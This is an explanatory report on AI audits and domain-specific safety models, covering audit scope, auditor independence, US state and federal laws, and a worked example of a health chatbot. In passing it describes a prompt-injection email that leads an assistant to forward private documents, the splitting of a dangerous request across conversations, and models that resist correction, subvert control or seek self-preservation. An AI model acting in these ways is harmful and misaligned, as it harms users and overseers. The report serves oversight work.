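# Regular third-party audits and domain-specific models as responses to threats from generative AI

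## The threats, the two responses and the terms they use

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Its spread has brought new threats and made old ones cheaper to carry out. Two responses recur in policy debates. One is the third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a system or a company, ideally at regular intervals, and reports a conclusion. The other is the domain-specific model, which a developer trains for a single risk area, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, to block misuse or strengthen defences in that area.

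### Models and systems

A model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and parameters (often called weights), which are the numbers set during training. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed this definition in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, many of which blur the line between a model and a system.

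People rarely use a model on its own. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The additions usually go well beyond an interface and can include filters, data sources, user controls, tools such as web search, and standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. A generative system is the model together with all of these components.

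A Chinese court had to distinguish between a model and the system around it in the case of AlienChat, a chat application whose developers it convicted of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model because components of the surrounding system had elicited the behaviour. An examiner who tested only the model might have found nothing wrong. Such a test can just as easily overstate the danger, since a filter may block dangerous questions that the model would readily answer.

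### Four kinds of threat

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It sorts the risks into four groups, which in plainer terms are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures and harm to users.

Deliberate misuse covers cyberattacks, fraud, large-scale disinformation, sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, and work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, or with access bought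 from illegal resellers. The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Unintended behaviour occurs when a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, even without an attacker. It happens because the system lacks the necessary ability, pursues the wrong goal or has poor safeguards. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a system that permanently deletes critical files. They also include loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct a system, or it resists their attempts to do so.

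Security failures occur when someone attacks the AI system itself, for example by stealing the weights, extracting customers' data or sabotaging the model. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's November report partly belong in this category because they sell access to models without the right to do so.

Harm to users is the hardest of the four threats to define. Brundage and colleagues use the term "emergent social phenomena" for emotional dependence on a chatbot, psychosis that a system induces or reinforces, and help with self-harm. These harms can occur without a malicious person or an obvious malfunction. They are also the least covered by existing rules. Brundage and colleagues compared company safety policies with two American state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All of them fully covered information security, but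 the company policies and the EU code covered harm to users only in part, and the state laws did not cover it. A company could therefore comply with its own policy and both state laws without anyone having closely examined how its product affects users.

To check the list, the same researchers went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of AI failures. The four groups covered all of them except incidents that did not involve frontier systems, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is decent evidence that the list fits what people report, but weaker evidence about slow or diffuse harms, which seldom produce an incident to log. Brundage and colleagues deliberately set aside some of these harms, including the gradual loss of human skills.

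### Audit, evaluation, red teaming and certification

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, or an uplift study, which measures how much a system adds to what people could do without it. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" for the formal, systematic process that an organisation carries out, and "evaluation" for the assessment of the model during that process.

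Auditing involves more than testing. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, auditors verify whether a company's claims are true and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot refuses to help write malicious software. An evaluator would send the chatbot many such requests and count the refusals. An auditor might commission that test, but would also want to know whether the safeguard runs for every customer, who can switch it off, and whether the company has changed it since the test. If one group of customers has no safeguard, that is a finding, meaning a specific fact that may call for a remedy. The auditor then has to say whether the company's claim holds, and with how much confidence.

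Whether an examination should be called an "audit" also depends on the examiner's independence. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) accepts that a company's internal unit can carry out an audit of some value if it has enough power and independence, but suggests that a product team's examination of its own product is better called "evaluation" or "assurance".

Red teaming means that experts attack a system to find its faults. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as organised testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled setting and together with the developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating it as one part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A red team that breaks a safeguard has shown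 that the safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful attempt shows much less, because the result depends on the attackers' skill and the time they had.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Conformity assessment*, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A buyer should check what those requirements cover. For example, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for the bodies that certify an organisation's AI management system, which is roughly the policies and procedures it uses to run its AI work. Such a certificate can be valid without being evidence that a particular chatbot withstands attack.

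US lawmakers have begun to take up several of these arrangements at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes recent state laws, federal bills and executive action. Some proposals call for independent audits of particular uses of AI, and others for "independent verification organizations" that would certify that models meet specific claims or requirements.

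### Domain-specific models

The EU AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A domain-specific model is one trained, or further trained, for one subject or risk area. Developers very often make one by further training a general-purpose model on material from the chosen field, so the difference between the two is a matter of degree and purpose.

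Domain-specific models have two main uses against threats. One is as a safety classifier, which labels requests, answers or training documents as belonging to a risk area so that the surrounding system can block or remove them. A classifier needs to recognise, for example, that a string of letters is part of a viral genome or that a piece of code looks like malware, but it doesn't need to hold a conversation. The other use is as a restricted specialist model, which its developer tunes to be good at a dangerous field and offers only to vetted users, such as security teams who look for weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker finds them.

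The term "domain-specific" also covers medical and legal assistants, which causes some confusion. A hospital that buys a medical model wants fewer wrong answers about drugs and symptoms, and a law firm wants citations to cases that exist. Both want reliability, so the threat these models address, if any, is unintended behaviour. More accurate answers about dosage do not stop a person who wants help with a pathogen. Training on a sensitive subject could make a model more useful to that person unless the developer adds safeguards.

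### How each response is supposed to work

According to Diakopoulos, audits produce information that others must understand, use and apply, so they do not guarantee accountability. Even a very good audit protects people only if someone acts on it, such as a company that repairs the fault, a regulator that imposes a penalty, or a customer who buys another product. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

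Specialised models can act directly against a threat. A classifier can stop a request during the conversation, without waiting for a committee, and a specialist model can help a defender fix a security vulnerability the same day. Their scope is narrow, however. A classifier for biological weapons does not detect fraud, and it protects only the systems in which it is installed. Classifiers also make errors, so somebody has to check whether they work, which is one reason the two responses compete less than they first appear to.

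### What experts expected in 2024

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models could take. The experts rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible, and each expert chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

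Depending on the risk, between 62 and 87 per cent of respondents agreed that third-party audits would reduce it. About 98 per cent thought audits feasible, and almost two-thirds included them in their ten chosen measures. Only a few other measures did about as well, including reporting safety incidents (70 to 91 per cent) and assessing risk before release (70 to 86 per cent). For filtering inputs and outputs, the measure closest to a safety classifier, agreement ranged from 51 to 84 per cent.

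These figures are weaker evidence for regular audits than they seem. The experts rated audits of models *before* deployment, whereas the proposal for regular audits concerns systems already in use. Uuk and colleagues also told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions isolate the merit of the idea but exclude most of what can go wrong with an audit, and several participants objected that the measures depended on those very conditions. The sample leaned towards academia and non-profit organisations, with under 8 per cent from industry, and only a quarter of the 303 people approached completed the questionnaire. The survey recorded informed opinion about models of the GPT-4o generation and did not measure harm prevented.

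In written comments, experts pointed out that many risks have no standard evaluation method, that audits can be flawed or biased, and that tests before release are poor predictors of real-world effects. Some doubted that governments had the expertise to audit, and some feared that audits would delay innovation. Others thought audits were best suited to specific, well-defined risks and wanted ongoing monitoring as well. Several worried that having outsiders assess a company's own testing, a related idea, could lead to conflicts of interest and "rubber stamps".

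The experts also had doubts about the tools on the other side. Filters seemed promising where harmful content can be clearly defined, as with weapons or hacking, but much less so for bias or threats to democracy, and sophisticated users might get round them in any case. Identity checks on users, which any scheme for vetted access needs in some form, drew the most votes for "not feasible" of all 27 measures, though that was only 9 per cent. None of the measures was a specialist model for defenders, but one expert, commenting on risk thresholds, raised the idea behind such models, that the most effective offensive systems might also be the best defensive ones.

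### The question of displacement

Several experts told Uuk and colleagues that restrictions on capabilities could drive development underground or that skilled programmers could easily get around them. Many also thought identity checks would be hard to apply to open models that people run on their own machines. These comments reflect a worry about displacement, which occurs when a safeguard moves misuse to another tool, target, method or risk area instead of preventing it.

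The attacks in the NCSC's report look like displacement, since the attackers relied on open models and illegal resellers, where a provider's filters and identity checks have little or no effect. This does not prove displacement, because the attackers may never have tried a guarded service, or may simply have chosen the cheapest option. Martin adds that the agency described the hacking software as "originally designed for red teaming", which means that attackers had obtained a specialist tool built for defence.

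A safeguard does not always push misuse elsewhere, because some people give up when the easy route closes. Misuse can also fall beyond the place where the safeguard was applied, for instance because would-be attackers overestimate how far the protection reaches. This effect is called a diffusion of benefit. A developer that sees fewer dangerous requests on its own service cannot tell from that number whether misuse has moved, stopped or also fallen elsewhere. To find out, someone has to measure misuse on other services and by other methods as well.

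## Deciding what the audit covers

An audit starts with its scope, a written statement of what the auditor will examine. The scope limits the conclusions the auditor can draw. If an auditor tests only a company's public chatbot, even careful testing reveals little about the version the company sells to hospitals. One workable way to set the scope is to list the systems in use, then the claims and rules to check, then the risk areas, and finally the parts of the organisation to examine.

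### Drawing up the scope

A company usually has more systems than its product page suggests. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier developers keep many at once, including research models that never leave the company, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A company may forget some of these or prefer not to mention them, so the auditor has to compare its list with other records. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist from an industry body for cloud security, for example, the auditor takes an inventory from the developer's model registry and checks it against the logs of training runs and the pipelines that put models into use. If a model appears in the logs but not in the inventory, the omission is itself an audit finding.

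Organisations that buy AI services have a different gap in their lists, which leave out tools that staff adopt without telling anyone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) includes a check on whether an organisation can detect unapproved AI services and whether its rules cover internal bots and plug-ins.

The claims come from advertising, safety policies, contracts and technical documents. To be worth auditing, a claim must be specific enough for evidence to show it false, which "our assistant is safe" is not. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators build their whole assessment around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists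 four that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that pointed towards it.

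An auditor would need training records to check one claim, test results for another, and logs of internal use for a third, so a good list of claims determines much of the rest of the audit's scope.

A company that claims very little would have an easy audit if auditors checked only its claims. Brundage and colleagues therefore have auditors also judge the company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Even these standards may not be enough. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, distinguish compliance audits, in which auditors compare a system with fixed standards, from risk audits, in which they ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. They argue that nobody can write standards for most of the harms a general-purpose model might cause, because people adapt it to so many uses. The audit's scope should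 leave some time for problems that no claim or rule covers.

Brundage and colleagues sort risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures and harm to users. These groups are a reasonable start, but they suit frontier developers better than other organisations. Mökander and colleagues start from an older list of six risk areas, which includes discrimination, misinformation and environmental harm. The Brundage list has no separate group for discrimination, so an employer that copied it to audit a recruitment tool could miss the main danger. Whichever list an organisation uses, it should record why it left an area out, so that readers can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

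The last choice is which parts of the organisation to examine. The easiest way to decide is to identify who could make each claim false. If a company claims that every message passes through a filter, the scope should include the engineers who can switch the filter off and whoever approves such a change.

An audit scope that names each model, training stage and set of records would leave less room for later disputes about what was agreed. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to study training, evaluations and internal deployment. By early December the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one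 model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that outside researchers thought the limits on access could prevent a definitive finding. These reports do not establish who is right.

### The three-layer blueprint and the frontier proposal

Mökander and colleagues divide the work into three audits, each done by an independent outside body. The audits follow a model from the company that develops it to the product people use.

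| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The developer's procedures, incentives, records of how it built the model, and division of responsibility | The most: staff, facilities, internal documents and sometimes training data |
| Model audit | The model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it: performance, resistance to leaking training data, behaviour on unexpected inputs, and the training data | The model and its training data, but not the company's internal processes |
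| Application audit | A product built on the model: whether its purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, and how it affects people | The least: ordinary use of the product, and in some cases its input data |

The results of one audit feed into the others. If a model audit finds that a model gives unreliable answers about drug interactions, the auditor of a pharmacy chatbot built on that model would check whether the chatbot's designers allowed for this weakness. Logs from the chatbot would go to the model's developer, and a governance audit would check that the developer has a way of acting on them. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that designs and distributes generative models, but use application audits more selectively.

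They also give three criteria for choosing what to test in a model before its uses are known. A characteristic should be linked to a specific risk, carry over predictably into products, and be measurable with existing tools. Unjust discrimination often can't be measured this way at the model layer, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. It fits better in an application audit, where the auditor knows whom the product affects.

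Under the frontier proposal by Brundage and colleagues, a lead auditor examines the company as a whole through three "lenses". The first is models and systems, including filters and user authentication. The second is computing hardware, including how much the company has, how well it protects that hardware and what it uses it for. The third is governance, which covers who decides on development and release, how the company responds to incidents and whether its culture tolerates cutting corners.

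The most obvious difference is hardware, which has no layer of its own in the 2024 blueprint. Brundage and colleagues include it because computing records can reveal undeclared activity. If a company cannot account for a large share of its computing, it may have run a major training project that the auditor does not know about, or it may not fully understand its own activities. The blueprint's model audit takes place before release, whereas the frontier proposal's audits continue throughout development and use, and include models that only employees can access. The blueprint also allows separate auditors for separate layers, while the frontier proposal has a lead auditor who combines specialists' work into one assessment of the company.

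The two proposals also cover different companies. The blueprint by Mökander and colleagues extends to the products that other firms build on a model. They considered governance audits for those firms too, but left them out to keep the scheme practical. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy or integrate someone else's model without significantly extending its abilities, although they add that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. For an ordinary company with a chatbot, the blueprint therefore covers the product, but neither proposal covers much of the company's internal management, so the company has to borrow from both.

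### Four errors of partial scope

An auditor can be right about everything in an audit's scope and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of this "abstraction error", in which someone treats a part as if it were enough to judge the whole.

An audit that covers only a company's best-behaved system can miss the greater danger. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the company's flagship chatbot reliably refuses to write malicious software, while engineers there use an unfiltered version that can read and change the company's code. Similarly, Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that a test of the final version comes too late to catch them.

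The parts around the model can change after an audit, which is called *configuration drift*. Suppose an auditor tests a customer-service assistant in March. In April the company lets the assistant issue refunds, and in May it relaxes a filter because customers have complained about false alarms. The model is the same, but the March conclusion no longer describes the system in use. An audit also fails to describe the public system if the auditor tests a trial copy that never matched it.

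Answers or tools that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model may refuse a dangerous request but answer harmless-looking pieces of it in separate conversations, and the user can then combine the answers. Similarly, an assistant that can read a person's email may be safe, and so may one that can send files. If the same assistant can do both, a stranger could send the person an email with hidden instructions to forward private documents.

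A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those protections. An audit that covers only the public service would miss this weakness.

The evidence for the four errors is uneven. For weak internal security, Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. They support the other three by reasoning about how AI companies operate, without measuring how often audits go wrong in these ways. That reasoning is sound enough to help decide what an audit covers, but a company can't use it to determine which error is most likely in its own case.

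### A worked example: a health chatbot

Fernhill, an invented company, runs a public chatbot that gives health advice. It pays for access to a general-purpose model that runs on the model developer's computers. Fernhill adds standing instructions, a library of medical guidance that the chatbot consults, and a self-harm classifier, which reads each message and shows a crisis helpline when it detects danger. Fernhill made the classifier by further training a small open-weight model on conversations that clinicians labelled. The company now wants an annual audit.

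Fernhill's list of systems begins with the website and the phone app. A search of its contracts turns up a third version, which it supplies to employers for their staff, and the support team uses an internal tool that summarises conversations. Fernhill adds both to the list. If it had listed only the website, it could have audited the system with the fewest problems and never learned that the employers' version runs the classifier at a less sensitive setting.

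Fernhill advertises that the chatbot "spots signs of crisis". For the audit, Fernhill restates this as a claim that evidence could refute: the classifier checks every message in every public version, and whenever it flags a message, the next reply mentions the helpline. Fernhill makes a separate claim about the share of self-harm messages the classifier detects, since it could check every message and still miss many of these. The audit also covers Fernhill's promise to keep conversations private, the data-protection and health rules it must follow, and the licence terms of the general-purpose model. If those terms prohibit medical advice, the auditor has a serious finding before testing starts.

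The audit puts harm to users first, then unintended behaviour, such as giving a wrong dose, and then security, because the conversations contain health information. It gives less attention to deliberate misuse. Somebody could try to use the chatbot to reach the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, so the auditor checks whether the chatbot strays far from health advice, but leaves the developer's auditors to test the model's full capabilities in those subjects.

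Inside the company, the auditor needs to see the engineers who can change the classifier's settings, the clinicians who labelled its training data, the staff who handle reports of harm and the people who manage suppliers. Fernhill trains no large models and rents its computing, so the audit needs to cover hardware only as part of its review of suppliers.

| Part of the system | What Fernhill can have audited | What only the model's developer can open |
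|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Its answers in Fernhill's product, and which version Fernhill uses | Weights, training data, training records and unreleased versions |
| The developer's own filters | Whether they block test messages | How they work, who can change them and when they last changed |
| Self-harm classifier | Training data, labels, settings, missed cases and false alarms | Nothing, though the origin of the open-weight starting model may be unclear |
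| Instructions and medical library | Everything, including past changes | Nothing |
| Conversations | Fernhill's own records and who can read them | Copies the developer keeps, and who can read those |
| Updates to the model | When Fernhill learned of them and what it tested again | What the developer changed, and the tests it ran first |

The items in the right-hand column limit what the auditor can conclude, but the audit can still go ahead. The auditor can report how the whole chatbot behaved in tests and how well Fernhill manages it. As evidence about the model's training and the developer's security, Fernhill can offer only the developer's certificates, published safety documents and any outside audit of the developer. The scope should name these documents and state that the auditor relied on them without checking the facts behind them.

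### Comparing the scope with a published checklist

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which addresses companies like Fernhill that build products on models, divides responsibility in a similar way. If a company only uses a bought-in model, the supplier remains responsible for the security of the training process, and the auditor checks whether the company looked into it by reviewing contracts, certifications and audit reports. If the company has further trained a model, it is directly responsible for that training, including the security of the data. Both cases apply to Fernhill, which uses a bought-in general-purpose model and has further trained its classifier.

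Some of the checklist's items would improve the scope of Fernhill's audit. One is a map that assigns every control to the company, a supplier or the customer, so that each party is less likely to assume another is dealing with a problem. Supplier contracts should cover the right to audit, third-party assessment and the handling of changes. A small buyer may not persuade a large developer to allow an audit, but it can at least ask for notice before the model changes. The checklist also includes an independent audit at least once a year and a new one after significant changes.

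The Cloud Security Alliance's logging items need more thought in a health setting. The Alliance wants companies to record the content of inputs and outputs so that auditors can reconstruct what happened, but to avoid capturing sensitive personal data unless the product requires it and the company protects it properly. Almost every message to Fernhill is sensitive, so the scope has to include how long Fernhill keeps conversations and who can read them. Otherwise, the evidence for one claim could undermine another.

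The checklist's weak point is harm to users. A company following the control for outputs should block whatever behaviour its own policies and the law define as unwanted. The detailed steps concentrate on insecure outputs, harmful autonomous actions and manipulation by attackers. An auditor could confirm that Fernhill has an output filter, tests it regularly and reviews the results, without judging whether the classifier misses too many messages about suicide, so Fernhill has to add that question itself. This is consistent with the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines*, which calls the audit steps a generic guide that is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

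### How wide the scope should be

The obvious objection to a wide scope is that it costs too much and produces shallow work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) covers 243 controls. Not all of them would apply to every company, but one auditor checking them all in three working weeks would have to finish about 16 a day. At that pace, an auditor can confirm that a policy exists but can hardly find out whether anyone follows it. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into box-ticking, and point to financial auditing, where a focus on procedure can cause auditors to miss systemic problems. They also accept that some costs will remain however efficient audits become, and that responsible developers will be at a disadvantage if only some developers take part.

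A narrow scope can be sensible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that examines only OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, the tests the company uses to look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A small team can study one set of tests closely in that time, but its conclusions would not extend to how OpenAI protects its model weights.

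Listing a system takes far less work than testing it, so the objection is a strong argument against testing everything but a weak one against making a complete list. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may concentrate on particular components, provided that the auditor considers them as part of the whole company and words the conclusion to reflect that. Fernhill might need only a few days to find all its chatbot versions and compare their settings, which would be enough to reveal the less sensitive classifier in the employers' version. It could then spend most of its budget on the classifier, look briefly at the internal summary tool, and state in the scope that nobody tested the tool in depth.

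## Choosing the auditor and setting the terms

After a company decides what an audit will cover, it needs an auditor with the skill to do the work and the freedom to report the result. Such auditors are hard to find because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, and outside testers usually depend on those companies for access.

### The candidates

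Government institutes are publicly funded, so they do not need developers' fees. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of an Anthropic model and tested it for threats such as attempts at self-preservation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). NIST announced that its US AI Safety Institute had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to suggest safety improvements. Such testing has mostly relied on developers' consent. Politicians can also redirect an institute or cut its budget, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome unfavorable findings about them.

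Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing frontier models. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). That removes one source of pressure, but non-profits still need companies to give them access to unreleased models, and their donors may influence which risks they study. These groups are also small. The six people Apollo assigned to its OpenAI pilot would struggle to examine a whole company's security, hardware and management every year.

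Commercial auditors, such as accounting firms and security consultancies, have enough staff for large jobs and long experience checking records and interviewing employees. But their clients pay them, and they want to be hired again. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, argues that such firms risk their reputations. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also shows the limits of this safeguard, since the firm collapsed only after the false accounts had misled investors.

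Experience in other fields does not guarantee competence with AI. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses to prompts vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it benefits from criticizing those of its competitors, but a buyer can easily check for these gaps by asking each candidate for a sample report.

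Academics bring narrow expertise, for example in virology or suicide prevention, and often invent the methods that others use. Universities pay their salaries, but their research grants may come from AI companies. They also need to publish, which makes strict confidentiality awkward. Few research groups could run a full company audit every year, so academics probably fit best as specialists under a lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks all the necessary skills.

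Rival laboratories have the staff and computing to test a frontier model thoroughly. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A rival has a commercial reason to find faults, or to overlook them if it hopes for the same favour in return. It might still test a finished model usefully, but hardly any developer would open its training records to a competitor.

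Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a joint standards body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. Such a body could let the companies share costs and expertise. If they also controlled its budget and board, they would be supervising the organization that tests their models.

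An ordinary company needs different skills from its auditor. Fernhill, the invented company with the health chatbot, needs expertise in clinical safety and privacy more than in frontier research. It could hire a commercial firm to lead the audit and a university group that studies suicide prevention to judge the messages its classifier missed. It should not hire the clinicians who labelled the classifier's training data, because they would be checking their own work.

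### Ties to companies and to effective altruism

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

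METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. An auditor convinced that AI is extremely dangerous might read too much into weak evidence, whereas one with friends or future employers at a company might be too lenient. Neither tie shows that a particular finding is wrong.

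A practical rule would require each auditor to disclose relevant jobs, investments, close family ties and funding before work starts, and to keep people with direct conflicts off the team. Banning everyone with a connection to the field would exclude much of the available expertise. Auditors can better address concerns about ideological bias by publishing enough of their method for someone with different views to repeat the tests.

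### Who must commission an audit, and who has promised to

Three American states passed laws about AI auditors in 2026, but only Illinois requires frontier developers to hire one. The other main measures are a federal bill, a European code and a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers | From 2028 |
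| California SB 813 | Law | Has a state agency set criteria for "independent verification organizations", but obliges nobody to hire one | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from selling audits it covers | From 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 |
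| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill; in House committee when last reported, in September | Would require annual audits, and more frequent assessments of the largest developers | Not in force |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Requires adequate access, information and time for qualified independent evaluators | Already applies |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Commits each company to hire an external auditor | By 31 December 2026 |

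Illinois followed California and New York in regulating large AI developers, but it was the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These thresholds come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version that passed the first chamber.

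Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with this framework and the law's reporting rules, so a weak framework would make the audit easy to pass. The Act defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through one of a few listed routes. This definition excludes emotional dependence on a chatbot and most ordinary fraud.

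The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the public embarrassment of a bad audit may matter more.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. Besides annual compliance audits, it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are *adequate* and report at least every six months. This second requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

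The bill defines protection as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard for a verifier to judge, because an expert who can estimate whether a model helps someone build a weapon has no special ability to estimate the model's economic and scientific benefits, or to decide how much risk those benefits justify.

LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new audit duties on AI developers, so Congress could replace the Illinois rule before anyone completes an audit under it.

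MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the EU code's terms as reported by AVERI, the non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits. The code's provision concerns outside evaluators, so a company could satisfy it without having its management as a whole audited.

The White House pledge has the nearest deadline. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed standards to check against for the first month. A company can meet the December deadline by signing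 a contract, so how much the pledge achieves will depend largely on the contract's terms.

Earlier pledges give some reason for caution. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits, although it credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

### Payment and the choice of auditor

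The Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for annual audits. California's SB 813, as enacted and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state consider whether an auditor accepts only payments that do not depend on the result, and expressly allows the auditor to charge market rates to the company it assesses.

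These rules stop a company from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor that earns much of its income from one client and hopes to be rehired next year still faces subtler pressure to please that client. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that reduce this dependence. One possibility is an industry fund that collects a levy from every developer and pays auditors through a separate body. The fund would need its own protection from the companies, but no auditor would lose its fee for displeasing a single client.

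Until such a fund exists, a contract can fix the fee in advance, make it payable even if the company ends the audit early, and run for several years. It should also bar the auditor from selling the company advice on the safeguards it will judge. Over a longer contract, the auditor and client may grow too comfortable with each other. Changing the lead auditor every few years would reduce that risk while keeping some of what the team has learned.

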